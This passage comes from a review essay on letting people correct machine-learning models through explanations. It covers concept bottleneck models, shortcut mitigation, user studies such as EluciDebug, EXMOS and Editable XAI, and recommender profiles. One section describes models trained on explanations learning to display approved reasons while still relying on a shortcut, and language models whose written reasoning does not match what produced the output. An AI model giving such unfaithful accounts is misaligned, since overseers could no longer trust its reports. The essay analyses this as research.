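Koh and colleagues trained the system on data from about 36,000 x-rays, graded for severity from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The correct values came from radiologists' readings already on file, in most cases those of a single radiologist. The researchers also tried photographs of 200 bird species, where correcting several groups of attributes, such as wing colour, raised accuracy substantially. They call these results optimistic because they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, whatever the individual bird looked like, and assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute.

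When Koh and colleagues trained one version of the x-ray model with much more emphasis on severity than on the concepts, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. The part that computed severity had learned to use the first part's scores, which no longer corresponded closely to the concepts they were supposed to measure.

Later researchers have tried to prevent a related fault, leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information about the answer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that reduces leakage, and accuracy then rises with each further group of corrected concepts. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the second part with a language model that receives the concepts as words, without the scores. It also reports consistent gains from corrections.

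Language models can also write the list of concepts, which saves experts the work, but corrections may then make the system less accurate. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used a synthetic test about robots, with concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that correcting the concept scores lowered the classifiers' accuracy. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers replaced the scores with the classifiers' own yes-or-no answers, which left every answer unchanged. The damage came from replacing a graded score with a definite answer, so a user could make such a system worse by confirming something it already had right.

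Other recent results are more encouraging, though they rely on generous assumptions. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a picture that the model wrongly labelled "barbershop" because it had detected a barbershop sign that was not there. Deleting that concept corrected the label. In a larger test on two standard image collections, a program raised the scores of all concepts listed as present in each picture. Mild increases best balanced fixing wrong predictions with preserving right ones. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the concepts so that they no longer matched the pictures, which is good evidence that the meaning of the corrections mattered.

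*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for a picture and then classifies the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on pictures from the classes the system most often got wrong. But a program took the added concept from the correct class. A person who knew which concept to add would usually know the class too, and could correct the label directly.

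### Harder images

Misleading patches make a convenient test because the shortcut is obvious, confined to one place and useless in the test pictures. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on digits and clothes with such patches and on medical photographs of skin, where the misleading features had not been added by the researchers. Four of the results, as percentages of test pictures classified correctly, were:

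| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Counterexamples, as in CAIPI | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Reward for using relevant regions | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |

None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin photographs. Many of these contain coloured patches, which Friedrich and colleagues marked as irrelevant. After training with the penalty, the model's explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. It was useful to find this shortcut, which the researchers had not known about, but the model had still replaced one irrelevant feature with another.

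*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising a model's wrong reasons does not necessarily teach it the right ones, because it can make many other mistakes that nobody has marked. It also argues that if developers already know about a shortcut, removing it from the data is simpler and more effective.

Results were worse still on chest x-rays. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90 per cent of the sick patients came from one collection, and in testing 90 per cent came from the other, so a model that had learned to recognise the collection would do badly. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. The uncorrected model scored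 0.70, and the model trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty scored 0.57. In a similar test for pneumonia, where the images came with boxes around the signs of disease, the uncorrected model scored 0.20 and the model trained with the penalty scored 0.21.

Another method scored higher on pneumonia, at 0.68. It trains the network to respond the same way to an image and to a version with everything outside the box scrambled. But when the researchers removed the misleading link between collection and disease from the heart images, this method lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.63. Correcting a model for a shortcut can therefore make it perform worse if the shortcut was not there.

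### The limits of a simulated user

Friedrich and colleagues made the simulated user less reliable. In their first test, the user marked only part of each patch. On the digits, the penalty of Ross and colleagues still raised accuracy by almost 20 points, but the gain from counterexamples fell from 20 points to 7, because the copies still contained the rest of the patch.

They then marked arbitrary regions. One method lost 22 points and another gained 18, about as much as it had gained from correct marks. The gain is more troubling because, if a method improves a model no matter what the user marks, its success is not evidence that her knowledge helped. An experiment that uses only correct marks would not reveal this.

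Even an unreliable simulated user leaves out most of what makes correction difficult for people. A person has to notice that something is wrong, work out which highlighted input is causing it, and keep doing this over many examples. She may mark an input that looks odd but helps predict the answer. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) investigates whether the order of the examples also influences people's corrections. People may also share misconceptions, in which case collecting corrections from more of them would reinforce the mistake.

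Experiments with artificial patches also cannot measure how often correcting a word or feature that matters only in some cases would damage other predictions, as it did with "pitch". The researchers made the corner patch irrelevant in every picture, so a simulated user who marks it is right about the whole collection, and her correction can hardly damage other predictions. The email user was right about her own message and about what "pitch" often means, but her correction still made the sorter worse for another message.

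### Counting the same evidence twice

Real users pose a further problem because the explanation influences their feedback. In the "pitch" example, the sorter already treated the word as mild evidence of baseball. If the user says that "pitch" means baseball because the display has just suggested it, her correction adds no knowledge. The sorter would count its old training messages twice and rely more heavily on a pattern that may be a coincidence. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases.

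*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of showing users a model's estimates when asking for their feedback. The model predicted star ratings from the text of 500 Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Forty-eight students and researchers, 45 of whom were kept in the study, used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the model's own estimates for the other.

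The remedy is to work out what the user has added. Suppose the model shows a 60 per cent probability that a keyword is relevant, and the user thinks about it and leaves the slider there. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A program that treats her answer as independent evidence multiplies 1.5 by 1.5 to get odds of 2.25, which raises the probability to 69 per cent, although she has only agreed with the model's estimate. Daee and colleagues instead assume that her answer already combines the model's estimate with her own knowledge. They divide the odds she gives by the odds she saw. Here the result is 1, which means she has added no new evidence. If she had moved the slider to 80 per cent, her odds would have been 4, and her own contribution 4/1.5, or about 2.7.

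Without feedback, the model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Feedback from people who saw the model's estimates reduced it to 1.744, and removing the double counting reduced it to 1.705. The adjustment helped for every participant in that group. So people did know something the model had not learned, and showing them the estimates had hidden part of the value of that knowledge. The adjustment assumes that people combine evidence as probability theory prescribes, which they often don't, but the assumption was close enough to be useful here.

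### Training a model to display approved reasons

Another objection is that training on explanations can make them less faithful. A model can reduce a penalty on its explanation either by no longer using the marked input or by using it in a way the explanation method doesn't detect. Ross and colleagues' method, for instance, measures the effect of very small changes. Suppose a digit classifier depends on the shade of the corner patch in steps, so that a slight change has no effect but a large one changes its answer from 3 to 7. The derivative at the patch and the penalty would then be zero for every training picture, so the display would no longer highlight the patch even though the model still relied on it.

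This gives a technical reason to keep explanations out of training. An explanation that wasn't used in training is evidence of how the model works, but one shaped by training may only show that the model has learned to produce approved explanations. Written reasoning from language models carries the same risk. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that training often fits this reasoning to outside reference answers without ensuring that it matches what produced the output.

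Friedrich and colleagues found a mild form of the effect. They scored how strongly explanations highlighted the misleading patch in the digit pictures. The penalty of Ross and colleagues reduced this score from 23 per cent to zero when measured with the explanation method used in training, and from 60 to 32 per cent when measured with LIME, which was not used to train that model. The score of zero therefore overstated the improvement. But the penalty did more than hide the fault, because accuracy recovered fully, and a model trained on counterexamples had a similar LIME score of 37 per cent.

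The x-ray experiments are more worrying. For pneumonia, one of the penalties that Viviano and colleagues tested produced the explanations that agreed best with the boxes around the disease, but the model did no better than guessing. The best-performing method scored 0.68, although its explanations agreed with the boxes less well than those of the uncorrected model. Anyone who chose between these two methods by their explanations would have picked the one that performed worse. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and the differences between training and test data were extreme. On their artificial pictures, models with better explanations also performed better.

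The objection applies most strongly to methods that include the explanation in the loss. It does not apply to EluciDebug, which displays the same weights the classifier uses. It applies partly to CAIPI, because explanations determine which counterexamples it creates but the model trains only on examples and labels. Concept models must make every prediction from their concepts, although leakage weakens that guarantee. Developers who train on explanations can still test the result directly by changing the marked input and checking whether the output changes.

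## Experiments in which people see a classifier's reasons and correct it

People have to understand a classifier's reasons before they can correct them well. Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, the email sorter with an adjustable bar for each word, to teach people those reasons and collect their corrections in the same place. In this approach, which they call explanatory debugging, the program displays an explanation of each prediction, and the user corrects the program by editing the explanation.

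### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza and colleagues set out principles for explaining a classifier to users and for letting users correct it. An explanation should be sound (it doesn't describe the model as simpler than it is) and complete (it leaves out nothing the model uses). It also shouldn't overwhelm the reader, which is hard to reconcile with completeness when a classifier uses thousands of words. EluciDebug reduces this conflict by starting with only the ten most informative words. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them easily. The program should act on every correction and show its effect, however small. EluciDebug shows a green or red arrow beside a prediction when the classifier's confidence in it has just risen or fallen.

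In the 2015 trial, 40 people used EluciDebug and 37 used a version without explanations or word bars, in which they could only sort messages into folders. None had more than introductory programming experience. Both versions began with five hockey and five baseball messages already sorted and 1,185 unsorted. Participants had half an hour to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

To test understanding, the researchers then gave everyone three short messages about swimming and tennis and said that a classifier had learned from these alone. Participants had to predict how it would classify 12 new messages and explain why. A researcher who did not know which version each person had used graded the reasons. EluciDebug users scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, 52 per cent higher than the others' average of 10.4.

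Most of the gain came from words that had no obvious link to a sport but happened to appear in the training messages. EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. The two groups did about equally well on obvious words. Both did badly on the effect of folder size, the other factor the classifier uses: EluciDebug users scored 1.8 out of 8 and the other group 0.6. EluciDebug users could also see a list of the classifier's important words during the test, so part of their advantage may reflect what they could look up rather than what they had learned.

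Kulesza and colleagues measured the classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others. After half an hour, the classifiers of EluciDebug users scored 0.85, and those of people who could only label messages scored 0.77. Each action by an EluciDebug user raised the score by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 for the label-only group. The advantage per minute was smaller than the advantage per action because labelling a message is quick. The label-only group labelled 182 messages on average, while EluciDebug users labelled 47 and made about 61 changes to words.

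EluciDebug's advantage also depended on the short word list. The label-only version always used the ten most informative words, whereas EluciDebug users added about 35 words on average. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages each person had labelled, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher (0.94 versus 0.87). Correcting reasons was therefore most useful when labels were scarce. People who could label 182 messages in half an hour did better by labelling, as long as the classifier could use every word.

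People who understood the classifier better tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was only 0.28. This correlation was calculated across both groups, so it might partly reflect that EluciDebug users did better on both measures. EluciDebug users rated the helpfulness of their version 4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3 in the other group, and did not report a heavier workload.

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who could not correct the model, because they would see what was wrong but be unable to fix it. Their experiment could not test this, since everyone who saw explanations could also make corrections.

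### Separating explanations from feedback

In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues tested the prediction in two experiments, each with 180 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the hockey and baseball sorter. The versions differed in whether they showed highlights and in whether participants corrected labels, named words or gave no feedback.

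Participants each reviewed 20 messages, then rated statements about the model on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, the model was 76.5 per cent accurate and got five of the 20 messages wrong. In the second, the researchers trained it on 200 messages instead of 16, which raised its accuracy to 94.4 per cent, and it got two of the 20 wrong.

With the weak model, explanations increased frustration and reduced both trust and willingness to use the model. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The percentages who agreed that they would feel frustrated using the model were:

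| | No feedback | Correcting labels | Naming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Highlighted words | 73 | 62 | 48 |

Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that explanations without feedback made for an especially bad experience. That cell does have the highest figure, but the argument for linking explanation to control needs more than that. If explanations frustrate people because they can't respond, explanations should do the most harm where there is no feedback. In fact they raised the percentage by 23 points among people without feedback, 35 among people who corrected labels and 25 among people who named words. With about 30 people in each cell these differences are imprecise, and the statistical test found no significant interaction between explanation and feedback. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.094 for this test, but the F statistic beside it, 0.06, corresponds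 to about 0.94.)

Two separate effects would therefore explain the high figure for explanations without feedback. People disliked seeing the weak model's reasons, and they liked being asked for corrections. The written comments fit this reading. Smith-Renner and colleagues acknowledge that participants seemed frustrated mainly by the model's poor quality, which the explanations exposed, and less by their inability to correct it. One participant wrote, "I don't think it highlighted the best words in many cases". The highlighting method may have added to the problem, because with a weak model it could pick words that pointed to the other sport.

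The researchers never applied people's feedback during the session, so frustration fell because people were asked for corrections and expected them to count. A control that changed nothing could have the same effect. The experiment can't show how people would feel after seeing what their corrections had done.

With the strong model, people were less frustrated overall, and neither explanations nor feedback made a significant difference to their frustration. Explanations made people think they understood the model slightly better. Trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback, but the only significant difference between versions was that 90 per cent of people who had neither said they would trust the model, compared with 63 per cent of those who had to name words without seeing the model's own. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback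 without knowing why the model needs it.

They also recommend against explaining a good model without letting people give feedback. The trust ratings support this only weakly. Among people who could not give feedback, 73 per cent of those who saw highlights said they would trust the strong model, compared with 90 per cent of those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's stated wish to give feedback is better support. In both experiments, they rated its importance at more than 6 out of 7 on average, whichever version they had used.

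### Whether explanations improve the corrections

After the sessions, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to the model and measured its accuracy on other messages. These are the average gains in percentage points:

| | Corrected labels | Named words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (76.5 per cent) | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| Strong model (94.4 per cent) | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Naming words helped more than correcting labels, but the participants who named words also supplied more information. Each of them gave about 60 words, each assigned to a sport, while each participant who corrected labels gave 20 labels.

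Seeing the model's reasons made almost no difference. In both experiments, the gains with and without highlights differed by at most 0.2 points. This does not fit well with the idea behind EluciDebug, that people who understand a model correct it better.

One possible reason is that the tasks differ. Anyone who knows the two sports can pick three useful words from a message about baseball without knowing how the model works. An EluciDebug user has to decide which words to add, remove or adjust, which is easier if they know which words the model already uses and how much each one counts. It's also possible that the EluciDebug users' efficiency came from being able to edit words and had little to do with the explanations. The trial's design can't rule this out.

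The highlights did change which words people chose. With the weak model, 28 per cent of the words named by people who saw highlights were among the model's top three, compared with 21 per cent for people who didn't. With the strong model, the figures were 52 and 40 per cent. Some people apparently repeated what the display had shown them, which creates the risk of double counting that Daee and colleagues measured. The repetition did no visible harm here, but it may have cancelled out some benefit from understanding the model.

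### The belief that models correct themselves

Smith-Renner and colleagues also expected explanations to give people the false impression that a model can learn from its mistakes, because people who can explain their mistakes often learn from them. To test this, they showed participants a message that the weak model had labelled wrongly and asked how the model would label it now.

Among people who had given feedback, 82 per cent thought the model would now get it right. Among those who had given none, 53 per cent thought so too, although nothing could have changed the model. When people in this second group were asked about their expectations in general, only 13 per cent said correctly that the model had nothing to learn from, while 28 per cent said that it would learn from its mistakes or described a similar misconception. In the second experiment, one participant wrote that "the machine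 gains consciousness".

Explanations did not cause this belief. Among people without feedback, 43 per cent of those who had seen highlights expected the model to correct itself, compared with 63 per cent of those who hadn't. But the procedure may have encouraged the belief. Every participant told the researchers the right label for each message, and some may have assumed that the model would receive these labels too, although the instructions distinguished them from feedback to the model.

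The belief matters for any product that shows explanations but doesn't let users correct the model, because a user who thinks the sorter has noticed its mistake with "Tuesday" has less reason to report it or keep checking. Smith-Renner and colleagues advise designers to say how the model treats feedback and to make sure people don't think they are giving feedback when they aren't.

### Feedback that lowers trust

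Other experiments from the same period found that giving feedback can have drawbacks. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces, with mistakes in 18 of the photographs, and presented the boxes as the work of an AI system.

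About half the participants corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them that the system would use their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only said whether each result was right or wrong. Over the three rounds, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent for some people in each group, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

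In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment, people who corrected the system trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Those who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to think it had used their corrections properly, but this did not restore their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the system improved and lower it when it didn't, because research on human teams has found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if the leader ignores it.

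The researchers suggest that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. A person who has to redraw a box spends longer on the system's failures than on its successes. Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment gives this idea some support. People who named words for the weak model rated its accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback, although they trusted it more.

The two experiments measured trust at different moments. Smith-Renner's participants rated a model they expected to improve but had not seen again. Honeycutt's participants had already watched two supposed updates and rated the system on its record. Hope of improvement may have outweighed the memory of mistakes in the first experiment but not in the second. The face detector also gave no explanations, and its users had to correct every mistake. Honeycutt and colleagues note that the effect might differ if people could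 choose when to give feedback.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, added explanations to active learning, in which a model selects examples for people to label, often those with the least certain predictions. They compared three ways of asking for a label: showing the example alone, with the model's prediction, or with both the prediction and an explanation. Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and prompted them to offer richer feedback than labels. But they also added mental work and caused an anchoring effect, in which people's judgments moved towards the model's.

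Anchoring is a particular problem for active learning because the model's least certain predictions are the ones that most need independent human judgment. People's reactions also varied with their knowledge of the task, their experience of AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, so an explanation that helps one person teach the model may distract or mislead another.

### Corrections that don't improve the model

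Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that quick feedback encourages people to fix the immediate problem and neglect the model as a whole. They studied sentiment analysis, in which a classifier decides whether a text is positive or negative. Users could add or remove words and phrases and see how each change affected the classifier's score.

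In the first of two experiments, 100 crowdworkers decided whether to keep particular words. Both a word's meaning and the reported change in score influenced them, but meaning mattered more. They were slower and less confident when the score moved in a direction they hadn't expected.

In the second experiment, 25 people who worked with machine learning did the task. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of texts, used a second set to calculate the scores that participants saw as they worked, and kept a third hidden until the end. On average, participants' changes did not improve the classifier's performance on the hidden texts. Even for those who finished with a better model, performance went up and down along the way.

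Wu and colleagues then simulated users who followed various strategies, varying the data, learning algorithm and amount of training text. None of the strategies significantly improved performance on hidden texts. The changes helped in a few cases, but only with models so poor that an ordinary model without human help would have done better.

These results are compatible with the gains in the sports experiments, where people had more to add because the models had been trained on very little text. EluciDebug began with ten messages and Smith-Renner's weak model with 16. Once Smith-Renner's model had 200, the gain from naming words fell from 9.7 points to 1.4. Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which choosing features did help a model trained on no more than 50 documents. A model trained on thousands of texts has already learned most of what people know about common words.

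People may also reject a good reason because it looks bad. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested words that were useful to a sentiment classifier but pointed in an unexpected direction. In reviews of some products, for example, "problems" may appear mostly in phrases such as "no problems". Without extra help, half the participants judged a word's direction correctly, and only a quarter also agreed that the model should treat it as strong evidence. Both results were no better than guessing. People did significantly better when the interface showed how often texts containing the word were positive or negative.

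A list of influential words alone would have encouraged these participants to remove supposed problems and make the classifier worse. They needed to see the data behind a reason to judge whether it was bad.

### Showing health workers the data

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of data with explanations of a model. Seventy people with experience of caring for diabetes patients, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The model had learned from the records of 768 women and had a test accuracy of 80 per cent. The records had obvious faults, such as many measurements entered as zero.

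Participants could exclude a type of measurement, set limits on its values, or choose from a list of automatic repairs. The program retrained the model after each change. One group saw a dashboard about the data, with the spread of each measurement and warnings about quality. A second group saw a dashboard about the model, with its main rules and most important risk factors. A third group saw both.

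After 15 minutes, 89 per cent of the people with the combined dashboard had improved the model's accuracy, and their final scores were significantly higher than those of either other group. The reported figures for the other groups were 59.25 per cent with the data dashboard and 40 per cent with the model dashboard. These may be swapped, since 59.25 per cent matches 16 of the 27 people in the model group and 40 per cent matches 10 of the 25 in the data group. The difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not significant.

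Interviews with 30 other health workers suggest why the model's reasons were not enough. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had views about which factors matter in diabetes, and they couldn't see what was wrong with the records from a ranking of risk factors, but they could from a large number of zeros. One participant said the zeros suggested that "there's something wrong in the system" and not with the patients.

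People with the combined dashboard reported a heavier workload. They trusted the model no more than the others and scored no better on a test of how it worked. Here again, people made better corrections without scoring higher on understanding, although the test may have missed what they had learned about the data.

Two features of the design may have inflated the success rate. Participants could try many changes and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the test data, so some improvements may have been lucky fits to those particular patients. Wu and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping a third set of texts hidden. The researchers also excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for not finishing, and the combined group was the smallest, with 18 people. If more people gave up on the most demanding dashboard, those who remained may have been unusually persistent. Every group saw explanations, so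 the experiment shows which ones helped more, but not how much people would have achieved without any.

### Editing a model's rules

The most recent of these experiments, *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to directly testing whether people gain from being able to change an explanation. It presented a neural network's reasoning as a flowchart of rules, such as whether a house has more than a certain living area. In one version, people could only read the flowchart. In another, they could rewrite it, and the program converted their rules into an equivalent network. A third version, CoExplain, also suggested improvements, either to the cut-off values or to the order and choice of rules.

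Forty-three university students used one version each for three tasks: predicting people's income, house prices and heart disease. For each task they had to guess what the model would decide in 20 cases, first with the flowchart hidden and then with it on display. The percentages of correct guesses, hidden and then displayed, were:

| Version | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
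| Read only | 66.6, 77.1 | 61.6, 61.9 | 60.5, 74.4 |
| Editable | 80.6, 87.5 | 82.5, 89.6 | 89.2, 92.8 |
| CoExplain | 81.4, 91.9 | 80.6, 87.6 | 84.4, 93.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation effect, the tendency to remember material better after producing it than after reading it. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

But the groups were predicting different models. To make participants disagree with the AI, the researchers had split the data for each task into two parts with different patterns. They trained the original model on one part and gave participants a guideline rule taken from the other. People with the read-only version had to predict a model that contradicted what they had just learned, while people who could edit had usually replaced that model with one based on the guideline or their own ideas. The experiment shows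 that people can predict a model they have written, but it can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of having a model that agrees with them. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving some participants a read-only flowchart that somebody else had already edited to fit the guideline.

Editing also made the model less accurate on data like those it had originally learned from. Accuracy fell from 78.9 per cent to 59.8 per cent when people edited alone and to 69.9 per cent when they edited with CoExplain. On data like those behind the guideline, the original model was 49.5 per cent accurate, compared with 71.4 per cent for models edited alone and 75.7 per cent for those edited with CoExplain, although the overall difference between the versions was not statistically significant there. Whether the edits improved the model therefore depends on which data resemble the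 cases it will be used on, and the researchers had decided that in advance in this experiment.

A user who disagrees with a model often can't tell whether she or the model has the better information. In a preliminary study with 14 other students, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. They also struggled to choose cut-off values, such as the blood pressure above which a patient should count as at risk.

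CoExplain made this easier. Its users spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing, compared with 7.2 minutes for people who worked alone, and they accepted about 90 per cent of the suggested edits. Many of the suggestions may have been good, but some users seem to have deferred to the program. After it repeatedly rejected age as a factor in house prices, one user said, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". When a program proposes most of the changes, users' approval is weaker evidence that the model reflects what they know.

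### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because some models were better than others to begin with. People could easily improve a sorter trained on 16 messages or find faults in medical records full of zeros, but Wu's participants had little to add to a working sentiment classifier. Model quality also affects how people respond to explanations. In Smith-Renner's study, explanations made the weak model look worse but did little harm to people's view of the strong one.

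The results also depended partly on the knowledge each task required. Most adults know which words relate to baseball, but few know how a word such as "problems" is distributed across thousands of reviews or where to set a limit for blood pressure. Wu's participants had expertise in machine learning, but it did not give them this knowledge. The health workers knew about patients, and they used that knowledge best when they saw the patients' data as well as the model's rules.

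The experiments also differ in whether people saw the model respond to their corrections. In EluciDebug, EXMOS and CoExplain people did see this, so they could learn by trying things out, though a quick response also tempts people to chase a score. In Honeycutt's experiment the system seemed to respond, but its changes were unrelated to the corrections, and in Smith-Renner's there was no response. Of these researchers, only Smith-Renner and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently, and their model did not learn from the corrections. Testing the case for linking explanations and feedback would require varying them independently with a model that does learn.

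Most sessions were also short, lasting between 15 minutes and an hour, and the instructions or the task usually prompted people to make corrections. Smith-Renner and colleagues point out that people who want to give feedback may not do so in practice. Alice would have to keep correcting her mail for months while also doing her job, and a rule she added during the hockey season might misfile messages after the season ended. A half-hour session is too short to show whether she would notice the misfiled messages, or whether she would still like being asked for corrections after a few seemed to do nothing.

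A bad correction in these experiments also didn't hurt anyone else. The health workers in EXMOS recognized that this could change if they used the system at work. Of the ten interviewees who had seen only explanations of the model, six worried that a wrong setting could lead to poor predictions. They suggested that staff make changes as a group, and another participant proposed that individuals submit changes for a panel of nurses and doctors to test and accept or decline.

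## Experiments in which people adjust recommendations, forecasts and decisions

People can judge whether they like a recommended song, so recommendation ought to be the easiest setting for user control. Forecasts are harder, because a user's correction eventually proves right or wrong. Decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, also have to be fair. In experiments across all three settings, people liked being able to adjust or challenge a system, but it was much less clear that doing so improved their results.

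### Inspecting and adjusting a music recommender

In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012), Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues tested TasteWeights, a program that recommends bands to Facebook users. It gives each of a user's friends a higher weight the more their musical tastes overlap with the user's, then scores each new band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. If friends with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 both like a band, the band scores 0.9. When the user raises the second friend's weight, every band that friend likes scores higher.

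Like Smith-Renner and colleagues, the researchers varied explanation and control independently, but their system responded to what people did. Each session had two stages. In the control stage, some of the 267 participants adjusted the weights of bands they already liked, some adjusted the weights of their friends, and the rest skipped the stage. In the inspection stage, some saw only a list of ten recommended bands. Others saw a graph that linked each recommendation to the friends who liked it, and those friends to the participant's favourites.

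Both the graph and the controls made people feel that they understood the system better. Adjusting friends raised perceived understanding by 0.58 standard deviations of participants' answers. Adjusting bands raised it by 0.39, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The graph raised satisfaction with the system by 0.41 standard deviations. People who had both the graph and the controls gained roughly the sum of the two effects.

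Knijnenburg and colleagues explain the results as a chain. People who understand the system feel more in control of it, people who feel in control think the recommendations are better, and both feelings make them more satisfied. The later links are less certain than the first, because the researchers decided who got the graph and the controls but measured understanding, perceived control and perceived quality with one questionnaire at the end. Someone who liked the bands might have been more inclined to say she had been in control.

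People who saw the graph also recognised more of the recommended bands, perhaps because a friend's name reminded them where they had heard the music. Recognising bands raised their opinion of the recommendations but lowered their satisfaction, because they were discovering less new music.

People's star ratings of the individual bands hardly changed. The average was 3.27 out of 5 without any control, 3.38 after people had adjusted their friends' weights and 3.15 after they had adjusted the weights of bands. Adjusting bands improved people's view of the system, but there was no sign that it led to better recommendations. Of the 267 participants, 194 still agreed that they would like more control over the recommendations, according to the answers listed in *Experimental Materials Used in the Study on Inspectability and Control* (Knijnenburg, Rao and Kobsa, 2012).

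The two-stage design also kept participants from using the explanation to guide their adjustments, which is what supporters of linking explanation to control care about most. Participants had to finish adjusting weights before they saw the graph, so nobody could notice that a former colleague's taste in heavy metal was behind three recommendations and then lower that colleague's weight. The experiment shows that explanation and control each have some value for users, but it can't show whether an explanation helps them use the control. Knijnenburg and colleagues left that question for a later study.

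### Editing a news profile

An earlier experiment did let people see a profile and edit it at the same time, and their results got worse. Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, built YourNews, a website that recommends articles based on what a person has read. Its profile of a reader's interests in a topic consists of the 100 most important words in those articles, each with a weight. It compares the profile *p* with a new article *a* by computing

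similarity(*p*, *a*) = Σ *p*ᵥ*a*ᵥ / (‖*p*‖ ‖*a*‖),

where *p*ᵥ and *a*ᵥ are the weights of word *v* in the profile and the article, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of each set of weights. Articles with higher scores go nearer the top, with a deduction for older news.

Readers could see the words in their profile, remove any of them with a click and add their own. Removing a word set its *p*ᵥ to zero, so every article containing the word lost that part of its score. The list of articles changed immediately.

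Ten graduate students acted as information analysts. They collected articles about school shootings and food contamination in two sessions, which simulated visits to the site ten days apart. Each student used the editable version for one topic and an ordinary version, with a hidden profile, for the other. The researchers rated the relevance of every article the system showed.

In the second session, more than 90 per cent of the articles at the top of the ordinary version's lists were relevant. The editable version did significantly worse. In the students' own reports, 75 per cent of the items they selected with the editable version were relevant, compared with 87 per cent with the ordinary version. Reports written with the editable version also covered fewer of the main events, with 60 instead of 75 per cent for food contamination and 71 instead of 78 per cent for school shootings.

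Students who edited more tended to get worse lists. One removed 15 words from the profile for school shootings, and only 30 per cent of the top 20 articles were relevant. For two students who changed nothing on the same topic, the figures were 94 and 100 per cent. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one.

These figures depend heavily on a few people. Without the student who removed 15 words, the editable version's average for school shootings rises from 80 to 92 per cent, close to the ordinary version's performance. Bad lists may also have prompted some of the editing, because a reader who gets one has more reason to change the profile.

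Ahn and colleagues had expected a better result because they thought that people who saw the effect of their changes immediately would learn from their mistakes. In a 2004 study that they describe, readers had to wait for the next batch of news to see the effect, and these readers improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones.

Their main explanation for why this didn't happen is that users couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Immediate feedback only teaches people if they can recognise a worse list. The questionnaires fit this explanation. Students were equally confident in both versions' ability to find useful information, and they rated their experience with the editable one slightly higher (3.9 vs 3.4 out of 5), although the difference was not statistically significant.

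The other explanation is that some students may have removed words because YourNews kept recommending articles that repeated things they had already read, and they wanted to push those articles down the list. But removing a word such as "shooting" would also push down articles about new shootings. The profile let students choose topics but gave them no way to ask for something new.

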